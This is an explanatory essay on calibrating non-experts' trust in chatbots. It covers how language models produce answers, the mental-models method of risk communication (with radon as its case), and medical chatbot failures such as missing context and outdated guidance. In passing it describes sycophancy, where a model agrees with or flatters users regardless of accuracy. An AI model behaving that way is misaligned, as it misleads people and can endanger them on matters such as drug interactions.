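# What non-experts need to understand about language model failures in order to trust them appropriately

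## Language models, their failures, and what calibrated trust means

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product built around a language model, often with search, memory and other tools. People ask chatbots about tax rules, symptoms, homework and train times. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. People who act on every answer will eventually follow a bad one, but ignoring them all means giving up a lot of useful help. How well non-experts avoid both mistakes depends on what they believe about how chatbots produce answers and where those answers tend to be wrong.

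Many people are in this position. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Training starts with a very large body of text, which developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token came next in the original and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 90% and about 4.6 when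 p is 1%.

This procedure leaves a compressed imprint of the text in the model's weights, with some detail lost, rather than a list of questions and answers. Models can reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, but most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. A fact repeated on thousands of pages usually leaves a strong imprint. A fact from one parish newsletter may leave almost none, but the model still assigns a probability to every possible next word.

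After this first stage, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce several more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes it behave like an assistant. Developers train it further on example instructions paired with good responses. They also have people compare answers and use those preferences as a reward signal. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, developers can reward correct results directly.

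Post-training changes the same weights that the first stage set. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) lists as a misconception the idea that it only adds politeness to a neutral model. Lin's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose refusals on politically sensitive subjects come partly from the weights and partly from filters that the official app runs outside the model. Because the weights are public, independent groups could retrain the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions. The retrained versions refused less often and kept their ability to reason.

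The weights stay fixed while the model answers a question. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The software can be set to pick the most probable token every time or to draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose someone asks a model when a small town's bridge opened, and the model's probabilities for the year are 55% for 1931, 30% for 1932 and 15% for 1936. Software that always picks the most likely option answers 1931 every time, while software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities answers 1932 in three conversations out of ten. Developers can make the most likely answer come up more often by lowering a setting called temperature. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises 1931 to about 73%. Under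 any of these settings, the user sees one confident sentence giving one year, with no sign that the model gave the most likely year only a slightly better than even chance, or that asking again might produce a different year.

A chatbot combines a language model with other software. This software places hidden instructions ahead of the user's question, filters some inputs and outputs, and may let the model call a calculator, run a program or search the web. It adds the results to the text the model uses to predict the next token. A chatbot with search can therefore answer questions about last week, even though the model's weights are months old. The model still writes the answer token by token, so it can misstate a page it has just retrieved.

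Lin divides what users call memory into three things. The weights hold traces of the training text. The context window, a working space of limited size, holds the current conversation and any documents in it. The company's storage holds past chats, profiles and notes, some of which the product pastes into the context when they seem relevant. When a chatbot recalls a nut allergy that a user mentioned last month, this is normally because the product saved a note and added it to the context, not because the model's weights changed.

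Five of Lin's six misconceptions come from mixing up parts of this process. "Glorified autocomplete", for instance, fairly describes the first stage of training but is a misleading description of a finished product. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query public genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The lower scores came from several different models, so the comparison does not isolate the tools' effect exactly, but a difference that large would be hard to explain without them. A person's experience with a different chatbot, or with the same one when search was off, may therefore be little help in judging the answer now on the screen.

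The process also explains why errors are not spread evenly. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a model's output goes wrong, with a cause that someone can describe. The invented bridge is an example, because the model still produces a specific and fluent answer where the training text was thin. The result is usually called hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or that its supposed source does not support. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whatever the merits, has a different cause. People who rate answers can prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, and post-training then rewards agreement. Users who understand these two causes have reason to be more careful with an obscure date than with a famous one, and to avoid putting a preferred answer into the question.

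### Trust, scepticism, verification and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person expects the system to be right or helpful, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on a particular answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) places two steps between them, scepticism and verification. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against a source other than the model that gave the answer, and a person can do this and still miss the error.

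Trust, scepticism, verification and reliance don't always go together, even in ordinary situations. A traveller might ask an airline's chatbot whether she can claim a reduced fare after her flight, and be told that she can. She has used the assistant before and expects it to be right, so her trust is fairly high. But the answer sounds generous, and she wonders about it. She opens the airline's website to check, lands on a page about a different discount, and gives up. The flight is filling, so she buys the full-price ticket and counts on the refund. She was sceptical and tried to verify the answer, but she relied on it anyway. Her brother, who dislikes chatbots, asks the same assistant about baggage and ignores its correct reply without looking anything up. He also made a mistake, and more doubt would not have prevented it.

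In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The correct information was available elsewhere on the same site, but that helps only customers who have a reason to check the chatbot's answer.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways such a reason can arise. Something in the answer may prompt it, such as an implausible figure or a conflict with what the person already knows. Or the person may know that a certain type of content, such as a citation or a policy clause, is more error-prone or carries higher stakes. Knowledge of failure modes provides the second kind of reason, and it can help even when the answer looks flawless.

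These distinctions also matter for interpreting the research. Nearly all the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. So when a warning makes people follow fewer answers, it is often unclear whether they noticed something doubtful, checked the answers, or became less willing to use the system.

### Why less trust is not the same as better trust

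Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Overtrust means expecting more of the system than its record on a task supports, and undertrust means expecting less. Trust has to be judged task by task, because the same person can overtrust a chatbot on drug interactions and undertrust it on grammar.

An invented example shows how calibrated trust differs from trust that is merely low. A model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Three users each decide which answers to accept. A user makes a mistake by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

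| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

User A accepts every answer, including 20 wrong ones. User B rejects a quarter of the answers, most of them wrong, so 93% of the answers B acts on are correct. User C is the most suspicious and does by far the worst, accepting half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, as a coin flip would. Of the 50 answers C acts on, 80% are right, the same rate A gets by accepting everything. C trusts less than A but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so C only ends up rejecting 40 right answers along with 10 wrong ones.

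By this count, a campaign that turned many people like A into people like C would multiply their mistakes by two and a half, even though it could look like a success because fewer people would be following wrong answers.

The count treats both mistakes as equally bad, but often one is worse. Let w be the harm from acting on a wrong answer and r the harm from rejecting a right one. The totals are then 20w for A, 5w + 10r for B, and 10w + 40r for C. For a question about medication, acting on an error might be ten times as harmful as refusing good advice. With w at 10 and r at 1, A's total is 200, B's is 60 and C's is 140, while refusing every answer would total only 80. In general, C does less harm than A only when w is more than four times r, and above that same ratio refusing everything does less harm than C. So for someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, random suspicion is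 never better than both accepting everything and refusing everything. When w is more than 14 times r, refusing everything does less harm than even B.

Rejecting a right answer can also do more harm than accepting a wrong one. A person looking for a setting on a phone loses a few seconds by trying a wrong suggestion, and perhaps an afternoon by ignoring the right one. If r is twice w, A's total is 20 and B's is 25, so accepting everything is better. B does better than C whatever r and w are, because B made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Whether B does better than A, or better than refusing everything, depends on what is at stake, so no single level of trust suits every question.

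### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Whether people accept or reject an answer doesn't show how sure they are that it is correct, so researchers ask them to estimate that likelihood as a percentage. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used experiments to compare such estimates with the model's own confidence, which is a probability inside the system, not a feeling. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model gives to the option it selects. For a short answer, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Chatbots do not usually display either figure.

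In its simplest form, the calibration gap is people's mean confidence in a set of answers minus the model's mean confidence in them. In an illustration from Steyvers and colleagues, the model assigns its chosen option a probability of 46%, while a person reading its explanation puts the chance at 95%, a gap of 49 percentage points for that answer.

The calibration gap is human confidence minus the model's own confidence, whereas the amount by which people overrate the model is human confidence minus actual accuracy. Suppose people are on average 90% confident in a set of answers, the model is on average 70% confident, and 60% of the answers are correct. The calibration gap is 20 points, but people overrate the answers by 30. If the model's confidence had also been 90%, the gap would have been zero and people would still have overrated the answers by 30 points. A small calibration gap is therefore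 reassuring only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

For this reason, Steyvers and colleagues report measurements that take accuracy into account. They group answers by stated confidence and, within each group, find the difference between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the sizes of these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, which they compute for people and for the model separately and then compare.

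Expected calibration error ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy because overtrust and undertrust could otherwise cancel out. Suppose 50 of the 100 invented questions concern tax and 50 concern geography, and the model gets 30 of the tax questions and all of the geography questions right. Someone who is 100% confident in the model on tax and 60% confident on geography has an average confidence of 80%, which matches the model's overall accuracy. Their expected calibration error is still 40 points, because their confidence is 40 points too high on tax and 40 points too low on geography.

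The discrimination gap measures how much better a model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does. Separation is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The gap is the model's AUC minus the people's. If the model's AUC is 0.80 and its readers' is 0.60, the gap is 0.20, and some of the model's information about which answers are doubtful isn't reaching the readers.

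If acceptance counts as high confidence, rejection as low, and ties as half, users A and C both have an AUC of 0.5, and B has 0.81. A person can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who gave each of the 100 answers an 80% chance of being right would have a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5, because they would know how often the chatbot was right overall but not which 20 answers to check.

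## The mental-models method of risk communication

People need to know more than a chatbot's overall accuracy to decide which answers to check. But language models involve far more than most people will read about, so anyone explaining them has to choose what to include. Engineers and psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models method around 1990 to deal with the same problem for other hazards. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict it and decide what to do. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues give the standard account of the method in *Risk Communication* (2002).

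The method's central rule is that a message should tell people what they need to know and do not already know. In the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan and colleagues write that communicators break this rule surprisingly often. They ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft around staff or committees who may know little about the audience. If readers are confused or bored, the communicators may blame them.

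The classic case is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. People cannot see or smell it, but a home test kit can detect it. In 1987, experts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In polls, the public ranked radon at or near the bottom of a list of 25 (Bostrom, 1994, *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*).

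### From the expert diagram to the survey

Researchers start by drawing an influence diagram, which shows factors, decisions and outcomes joined by arrows. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) gives the example of an arrow from a person's age to severe COVID-19. The researchers draw on the scientific literature and on specialists in several fields, because one specialist rarely knows the whole process, and they call the combined account the expert model.

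A simplified diagram for radon would run from the gas in the soil, through cracks in the foundations, to the concentration in the rooms above, then to the amount people breathe in and their risk of lung cancer. Smoking would have its own arrow to lung cancer, since radon is more dangerous to smokers. The diagram would also include two decisions a homeowner can make to change the outcome: whether to test the house and whether to install something that keeps the gas out.

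In the chapter *Mental Models Interviews*, Morgan and colleagues advise finishing most of the diagram before starting the interviews, because it determines which topics the interviewer should cover. The interviewer tries to get people talking as much as possible while giving them as few ideas and technical terms as possible. According to Bostrom, the radon interviews opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." The interviewer then asked in turn about where radon comes from and how it moves through a house, what it does to people, how to test for it and reduce it, how it compares with risks such as smoking, and whether the risk in the interviewee's own home was low or high. Afterwards, interviewees sorted photographs, which could bring out knowledge they had not thought to mention.

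The order matters because interviewees who were asked early on whether radon decays would have learned from the question that it might. Open questions also turn up beliefs that researchers would be unlikely to put on a multiple-choice test. For instance, some interviewees said that radon came from garbage.

The researchers then coded each statement, recording it on the influence diagram if it matched something there and adding it to a separate list of non-expert beliefs if it didn't. Bostrom reports that 63% of interviewees said radon causes cancer, but only 21% named lung cancer, while 29% named breast cancer. She also reports that 58% said radon affects plants and 38% said it contaminates blood. These percentages are consistent with a group of 24 people, in which 21% is five people, so they are much better evidence of which beliefs exist than of how common they are.

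What interviewees left out was also informative. Half mentioned no way of reducing radon in a house, even when asked directly, and a fifth of all interviewees mentioned none in either the interview or the photograph task.

This is partly because people tended to think of radon as a lasting contaminant, like the toxic materials at the abandoned waste sites that the US government cleans up under its Superfund programme. In fact, half of any quantity of radon decays in less than four days, so less than 1% would remain in a sealed container after four weeks. The level in a house stays high only because more gas keeps seeping in, and it drops soon after the owner stops the seepage. Someone who thinks the house is contaminated for good has little reason to test it, since they would expect a bad result to reveal a problem they couldn't fix. Bostrom reports that more than 30% of the people studied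 both failed to mention decay and held beliefs about contamination.

Interviewing hundreds of people takes too long, so researchers use a questionnaire to estimate how common each belief is. On the radon questionnaire, people marked statements as true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false or false. Some statements were correct, and others were misconceptions from the interviews. Two of the first five were about how long contamination lasts. One was that contaminated surfaces stay contaminated until someone cleans or renovates them, and the other was that radon turns into other substances over a few days. The five-point scale separates people who don't know from people who are sure of something false. The first group may only need the fact, while the second probably also needs to hear why the belief is wrong.

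### Which gaps are critical

Morgan and colleagues note in the chapter *Development and Evaluation of Communications* that interviews and questionnaires usually reveal many more gaps and misconceptions than a short message can address. They advise concentrating on the facts that would have the greatest effect on the largest part of the audience. A critical gap is a missing or mistaken belief whose correction would change a decision that matters. Whether a gap is critical therefore depends on the audience and the decision, so the same fact can be critical for a homeowner but irrelevant to a tenant who is about to move out.

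With a complete numerical model of the hazard, researchers could calculate the share of people whose decisions each fact would change. If m is the share of the audience that lacks a fact, and c is the share of those people who would decide differently once they had it, then telling everyone the fact changes the decisions of a share m × c of the audience. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 homeowners who have not tested their houses.

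| Fact | Homeowners who lack it | Share of them who would then test | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon can cause lung cancer | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Radon decays quickly, and owners can fix a house | 700 | 20% | 140 |
| Lead is one of radon's decay products | 950 | 0% | 0 |

The third fact is the least known, but telling homeowners about it would not help them reduce radon. Bostrom uses it as an example of true but unhelpful information. The first fact is central to the expert model, but most of these homeowners already know it. The second is the critical gap. In practice, researchers seldom have such figures and must estimate m and c roughly, though the survey gives them a good idea of m. Morgan and colleagues also allow repeating a familiar fact when this makes the message easier to follow.

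Information about a risk can change people's decisions without improving them. Bostrom (1997) warns in *Risk Perceptions* that telling people how severe a risk is without telling them how to control it can cause undue worry. With chatbots, changed decisions that are improvements have to be counted separately from those that are new mistakes. A belief that keeps people from using reliable help can be as critical as one that leads them to accept errors.

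### Drafting and testing the radon brochures

Once researchers have chosen which gaps to address, they write a message that takes its facts from the expert model and follows the order of the reader's decisions. For radon, the stages are testing the house, testing again, fixing the problem and checking that the fix worked. Someone who has never tested needs different information from someone who has a high reading.

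The researchers then test the draft on people from the intended audience. In a think-aloud test, readers say what they are thinking as they read, which shows where they misread a sentence or look for something that isn't there. The writers revise and test again. Bostrom gives a good reason not to rely on professional judgement instead. Three leading experts on risk communication wrote a manual for chemical plant managers, with 14 sample risk comparisons labelled from very acceptable to very unacceptable. When researchers asked four groups to judge the samples, the groups' judgements did not correlate with the labels.

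*Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) compares two new radon brochures with one the EPA had distributed widely. An analysis of the texts alone found that the new brochures contained roughly the same expert facts but met higher standards on other aspects of content, and on structure and organisation. The companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), reports tests of three radon brochures on readers, using think-aloud sessions, practical problems and a true–false test that let people express uncertainty.

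A later review, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, gives more detail on the reader test. The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to their reading, then had them answer 58 true–false and seven multiple-choice questions, among other tasks. Readers of the new brochures showed more knowledge and made more favourable comments. Since the facts were roughly the same, the advantage presumably came from how the writers organised and explained them. But the brochures were meant for homeowners, not students, and the test did not measure whether anyone went on to check a house for radon.

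How well a risk booklet appears to work can depend on what is measured. The EPA's *Communicating radon risk effectively*, which did not test the mental-models method, compared four experimental booklets with the agency's *Citizen's Guide* and a one-page fact sheet. The study measured how much people learned, whether their sense of risk fitted the radon level measured in their own homes, and whether they felt they had enough information to decide what to do. The fact sheet did poorly on all three measures, and none of the five booklets, including the *Citizen's Guide*, was clearly best on all of them. The second measure is close to the idea of calibrated trust, and a booklet that teaches people a lot about radon won't necessarily do best on it.

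### Whether the method produces better messages

The evidence for the method across all topics, not just radon, is thinner than its reputation might suggest. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* is a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling its results. Its searches, in February 2014, found more than 100 papers that reported findings from the method. In 90 of these, the researchers stopped before designing and testing a message, and only 12 studies went that far.

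Eight of the 12 studies compared the new message with a control, usually an existing brochure on the same topic. Five reported assigning participants at random, but one of these only compared different formats of its own message, so only four randomised studies compared the new message with one made in another way. Only four of the 12 studies tested the message on people who matched its intended audience in both region and age.

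Eleven studies measured knowledge, and most found an improvement over the control or over people's earlier scores. But the same researchers often wrote both the message and the test, so they could include questions on points that the control brochure never covered. Only one study used a control with the same information, and it found no difference in knowledge.

That study, a 2004 trial by Downs and colleagues, also produced the most striking result in the review. They gave adolescent girls in the United States either an interactive video about sexually transmitted disease, a book with the same content, or a brochure. Over six months, girls in the control groups were twice as likely as those who saw the video to be diagnosed with such a disease, according to clinical tests. Very few studies of risk communication can show an effect on health. But because the book had the same content as the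 video, the benefit may have come from the video format rather than the method used to choose the content.

The other trial the reviewers single out for its design is Vogt and Schaefer's, from 2012. Young women in Germany read one of two brochures about contraceptive pills, only one of which was developed with the mental-models method. The researchers questioned them before, immediately after and three months later. Both groups learned a good deal, but the mental-models brochure did no better than the other on knowledge, attitudes or intentions. According to the review's abstract, all 12 studies found a positive effect on at least some outcomes. That is true of this trial only if the effect is measured from the women's starting point rather than against the other brochure.

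No control did better than the method's own message in any of the studies. That is encouraging, but researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished, and seven of the 12 teams included one of the method's creators, though their results were not noticeably better than those of the other teams. There is fair evidence that messages developed this way teach people something, but little evidence that they change behaviour. It is unknown whether they do better than messages developed by a quicker approach, because the studies rarely explain how the control messages were developed.

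### Objections to the method

The method counts a belief as mistaken when it conflicts with the expert model, so its results depend heavily on the experts being right. Experts often disagree. Bostrom's 1997 article cites a survey in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw greater risks than scientists who worked as business consultants. Experts also make value judgements when they decide which harms to count and how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a small but steady number of deaths, so a member of the public who weighs these differently has not made a factual error.

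Supporters of the method can reply that experts usually know more about how a hazard works, and that the interviews can correct them where they don't. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in Kenya, where poultry farmers were rejecting a chemical dip that could reduce foodborne illness. The experts had not known that consumers feared the chemicals and did not want to buy treated carcasses. The method requires researchers to add such factors to the expert diagram. This is a good answer when experts have overlooked something, but it is less convincing when an expert and an interviewee contradict each other, because the researchers still use the expert diagram to decide who is mistaken.

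Bostrom gives an example of how hard this can be. Some people say they can feel electric and magnetic fields when walking under a power line. Very strong fields do produce sensations, so the claim could reflect a disagreement about which circumstances count. But everyday exposure to fields that strong is extremely unlikely, so Bostrom concludes that the belief is probably a misconception.

A related complaint is that a search for gaps treats the public as deficient. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff reject what social scientists call the deficit model, in which communication fails because the public is ignorant or irrational. They argue that the fault often lies with scientists who have not found out what people need. The definition of a critical gap partly addresses this complaint, since a gap is critical only if it leads someone to make a worse decision by their own standards. But Bostrom points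 out that researchers who compare lay beliefs with an expert diagram can easily miss differences in circumstances, motives and values. For example, a patient may avoid a medical chatbot because she doesn't want a company to have her health records. If researchers concluded that she trusts its answers too little, they would try to correct a belief she doesn't hold.

The most practical objection is that the method takes a skilled team a long time. The team has to build the diagram, hold and code the interviews, run the survey and test several drafts, which may be one reason why so many projects stop early. *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* describes itself as a field guide rather than a cookbook and encourages readers to adapt the method. Rough judgements can replace the full calculation of critical gaps, and a few think-aloud sessions cost little compared with distributing a brochure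 that people misunderstand. But nobody yet knows which steps can safely be skipped. The scoping review found that researchers often described their procedure too vaguely to show which parts had made the difference.

### Adapting the method to new technologies

Radon was a fairly easy case because the physics was settled and the homeowner's choices were clear. With a new technology, experts may not agree on the diagram, and people may not yet know which decisions they will face. Researchers have adjusted the method in several ways for such cases.

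Some changes concern the expert model. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend asking audience members about their goals and options before deciding which science is relevant, and adding specialists if the interviews raise questions that the original experts cannot answer. A study of flash-flood warnings in Boulder, Colorado, drew on public officials and broadcasters as well as forecasters. Where experts still disagree, communicators can say so. Bostrom's 1994 paper distinguishes uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to disagreement about what the data mean, and mentions presenting alternative estimates as one way to convey it.

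Researchers have also adapted the method to messages with different purposes. When people have no immediate choice to make, researchers can test whether they understand the issue well enough to form a view. In a study of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, de Bruin and colleagues asked participants to write a scenario based on the information they had received. They found that diagrams, with or without text, gave a deeper understanding than text alone. Researchers can also limit a message to correcting one belief that they are confident is mistaken. Read and Morgan, for example, set out to explain only how the strength of a magnetic field changes with distance from a power line, leaving aside the wider argument about health.

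The method is harder to apply to language models because they change quickly. People who learned that chatbots had no information about last week's news were right until the products gained search. A team that spent two years on interviews, surveys and drafts could be correcting beliefs about a product that no longer exists. Messages about why errors occur are therefore likely to stay useful longer than lists of questions that a particular model gets wrong.

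A 2026 experiment tested two of the method's principles on chatbots, but it did not cover the full sequence from expert diagram to revised message. Other research provides material for the remaining steps, including experts' accounts of how errors arise, surveys of users' beliefs and experiments with warnings. Using this work is much faster than starting afresh, but the method normally studies one audience and one hazard throughout. Findings about students using one chatbot may not apply to patients using another. If combining findings from different studies reveals a gap in understanding that appears critical, researchers still need to test its importance with the people whose decisions the message is supposed to change.

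## How experts explain a wrong answer and the harm it does

The mental-models method starts from an expert diagram, so applying it to chatbots requires one. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) links users' mental models to their trust and reliance. Lin maps the path from training to the text users see. The influence diagram below combines these accounts and extends them to the harm that may follow, using the other studies cited alongside it. It is based only on published work, although the method normally includes consulting a panel of specialists.

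### The influence diagram

| Outcome | Factors with an arrow to it |
|---|---|
| The answer is right or wrong | The question and the context supplied; how well the training text covers the subject; material the chatbot retrieves; post-training; chance in the choice of words |
| The user doubts it or not | The wording of the answer; what the user knows about the subject and about failure modes |
| The user checks it or not | Doubt; the effort of checking; the sources within reach |
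| The user relies on it or not | Doubt; the result of any check; how urgently the user needs an answer |
| Harm follows or not | Acting on an error or rejecting a right answer; the stakes; how easily the user can undo the action |

The diagram has no strong arrow from the first outcome to the second, because wrong answers usually read as smoothly as right ones.

Some invented figures show how the stages combine. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question and 100 of them get a wrong answer. Of those 100, 30% doubt the answer, half of the doubters check it, and 80% of the checks uncover the error. Everyone who finds no error acts on the answer. Then 12 people avoid the error (100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8) and 88 act on it. Doubling the share who doubt would help 12 more people avoid it. But if people doubt right answers just as often, doubling doubt would also raise the number of unnecessary checks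 on the 900 right answers from 135 to 270. People could catch errors with far fewer unnecessary checks if they directed their doubt at the kinds of answer that are most often wrong, but to do that they need to know how the errors arise.

### One medication question, stage by stage

A woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a sore knee. She asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen she can take but doesn't mention the warfarin. Taking both drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the right answer for her is to avoid ibuprofen unless her doctor agrees.

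The error starts with the context, which doesn't include the fact that she takes warfarin. The training text contains a great deal about ibuprofen and sore knees, but most of it was written for people who do not take warfarin, so the most probable reply is the standard dose. That dose is correct for most people who ask, so this isn't hallucination. If the chatbot searches the web, it searches for the question she typed and may well find a page that gives the same dose. Post-training can add to the problem if the people rating answers preferred an immediate answer to one that began with questions. If she had written that ibuprofen was surely fine for her, sycophancy might have made the chatbot more likely to agree.

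The reply gives a dose, a daily maximum and a reminder to take the tablets with food. It reads like the advice on the packet, and she took ibuprofen for years before her doctor prescribed warfarin, so she sees no reason to check it. Checking would be easy, since the leaflet in the box warns about blood thinners and a pharmacist could answer in a minute. Many health questions are harder to check. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out that people often lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer, so it may be more useful to decide whether to ask a chatbot that question at all.

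She takes the ibuprofen. A single dose will probably do no harm, but taking it for two weeks gives a stomach bleed more time to develop. She can stop at any time, but stopping won't undo a bleed that has already happened.

Undertrust could lead to the same result. Suppose she had mentioned the warfarin, and the chatbot had correctly told her to avoid ibuprofen. If she ignored the advice because she believed chatbots are always overcautious, she would run the same risk.

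### Missing context from the user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, the same models named one in 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. Some of the loss therefore occurred when participants described the scenarios to the models, and more occurred between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of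 those the participant added more symptoms later.

The three models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but a small demonstration with newer ones suggests that the problem remains. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague, harmless-sounding message and tried each once on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient first reported vomiting and guessed that it was food poisoning, but later turned out to be a diabetic who had skipped insulin. None of the three first replies to that case included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines.

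Hua and colleagues acknowledge that giving advice before asking questions is not always unsafe, and eight of the 12 first replies also asked at least three relevant questions. But a patient in pain may stop reading before reaching them. The models did better on the case that opened with chest pain, where all three began with emergency warnings and asked questions. Users therefore have most reason to volunteer details when the problem sounds minor. A short instruction to ask questions first eliminated the early self-care advice in all 12 replies, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines.

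### Outdated information

A model can be less reliable about recent changes even when they came before its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested this with 721 multiple-choice questions on points where a medical guideline had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the superseded one 15% and an unrelated wrong option 3%. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. The researchers suggest that new guidance appears in fewer documents than older guidance that has been cited for years. If so, an answer can be out of date even when the new rule was published well before the cutoff.

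Such changes can matter a great deal to a patient. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. A 2025 European urology guideline stopped recommending the drug after its US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn.

Giving a model the new guideline helps but does not fully solve the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for 1,709 revisions, 152 of them changes in dose or schedule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions, but only 77.9% of its answers included everything that had changed. Including every change is a strict standard, and 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct.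 Still, about one answer in 12 was clinically wrong even though the model had been given the new guidance, so a link to a current page does not guarantee that the answer follows it.

### Different answers to the same question

Health advice can change from one conversation to the next, as the date of the invented bridge did. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to OpenAI models three times each, in a new session each time. They measured overlap as the number of items two answers shared, divided by the number of distinct items across both. With web search on, the pages cited in repeated answers overlapped by only 17% to 18%. The diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts overlapped by about 62% to 66%.

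These figures measure variation, not error, since two good answers can cite different pages. But variation can be dangerous. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Asking again is therefore an easy way to catch some errors. If the answers disagree on something important, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, and the user should check another source. But answers that agree may share the same error. The woman with the sore knee, for example, could ask her question five times and get the standard dose each time.

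### Loss of detail in long conversations

People often explain what they need a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per message. One task was to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, with the fact that some melt given as a separate piece. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the complete instruction at once. Performance in the better runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

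The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and build on those guesses. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. If the woman mentioned her warfarin halfway through a long chat about shoes and stretches, advice near the end might not account for it.

Handa and Azad (2026) found the same problem in systems that search documents before answering. For *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, they ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and found an average loss of 11.7%, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%. One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost less than one point on average, but its results also became much less consistent. The average loss across the ten models is smaller than the one Laban and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that the problem is fading, because Handa and Azad used short factual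 questions and Laban and colleagues used tasks such as programming and summarising.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' follow-up questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 after the first question. Harder follow-up questions may explain some of that fall.

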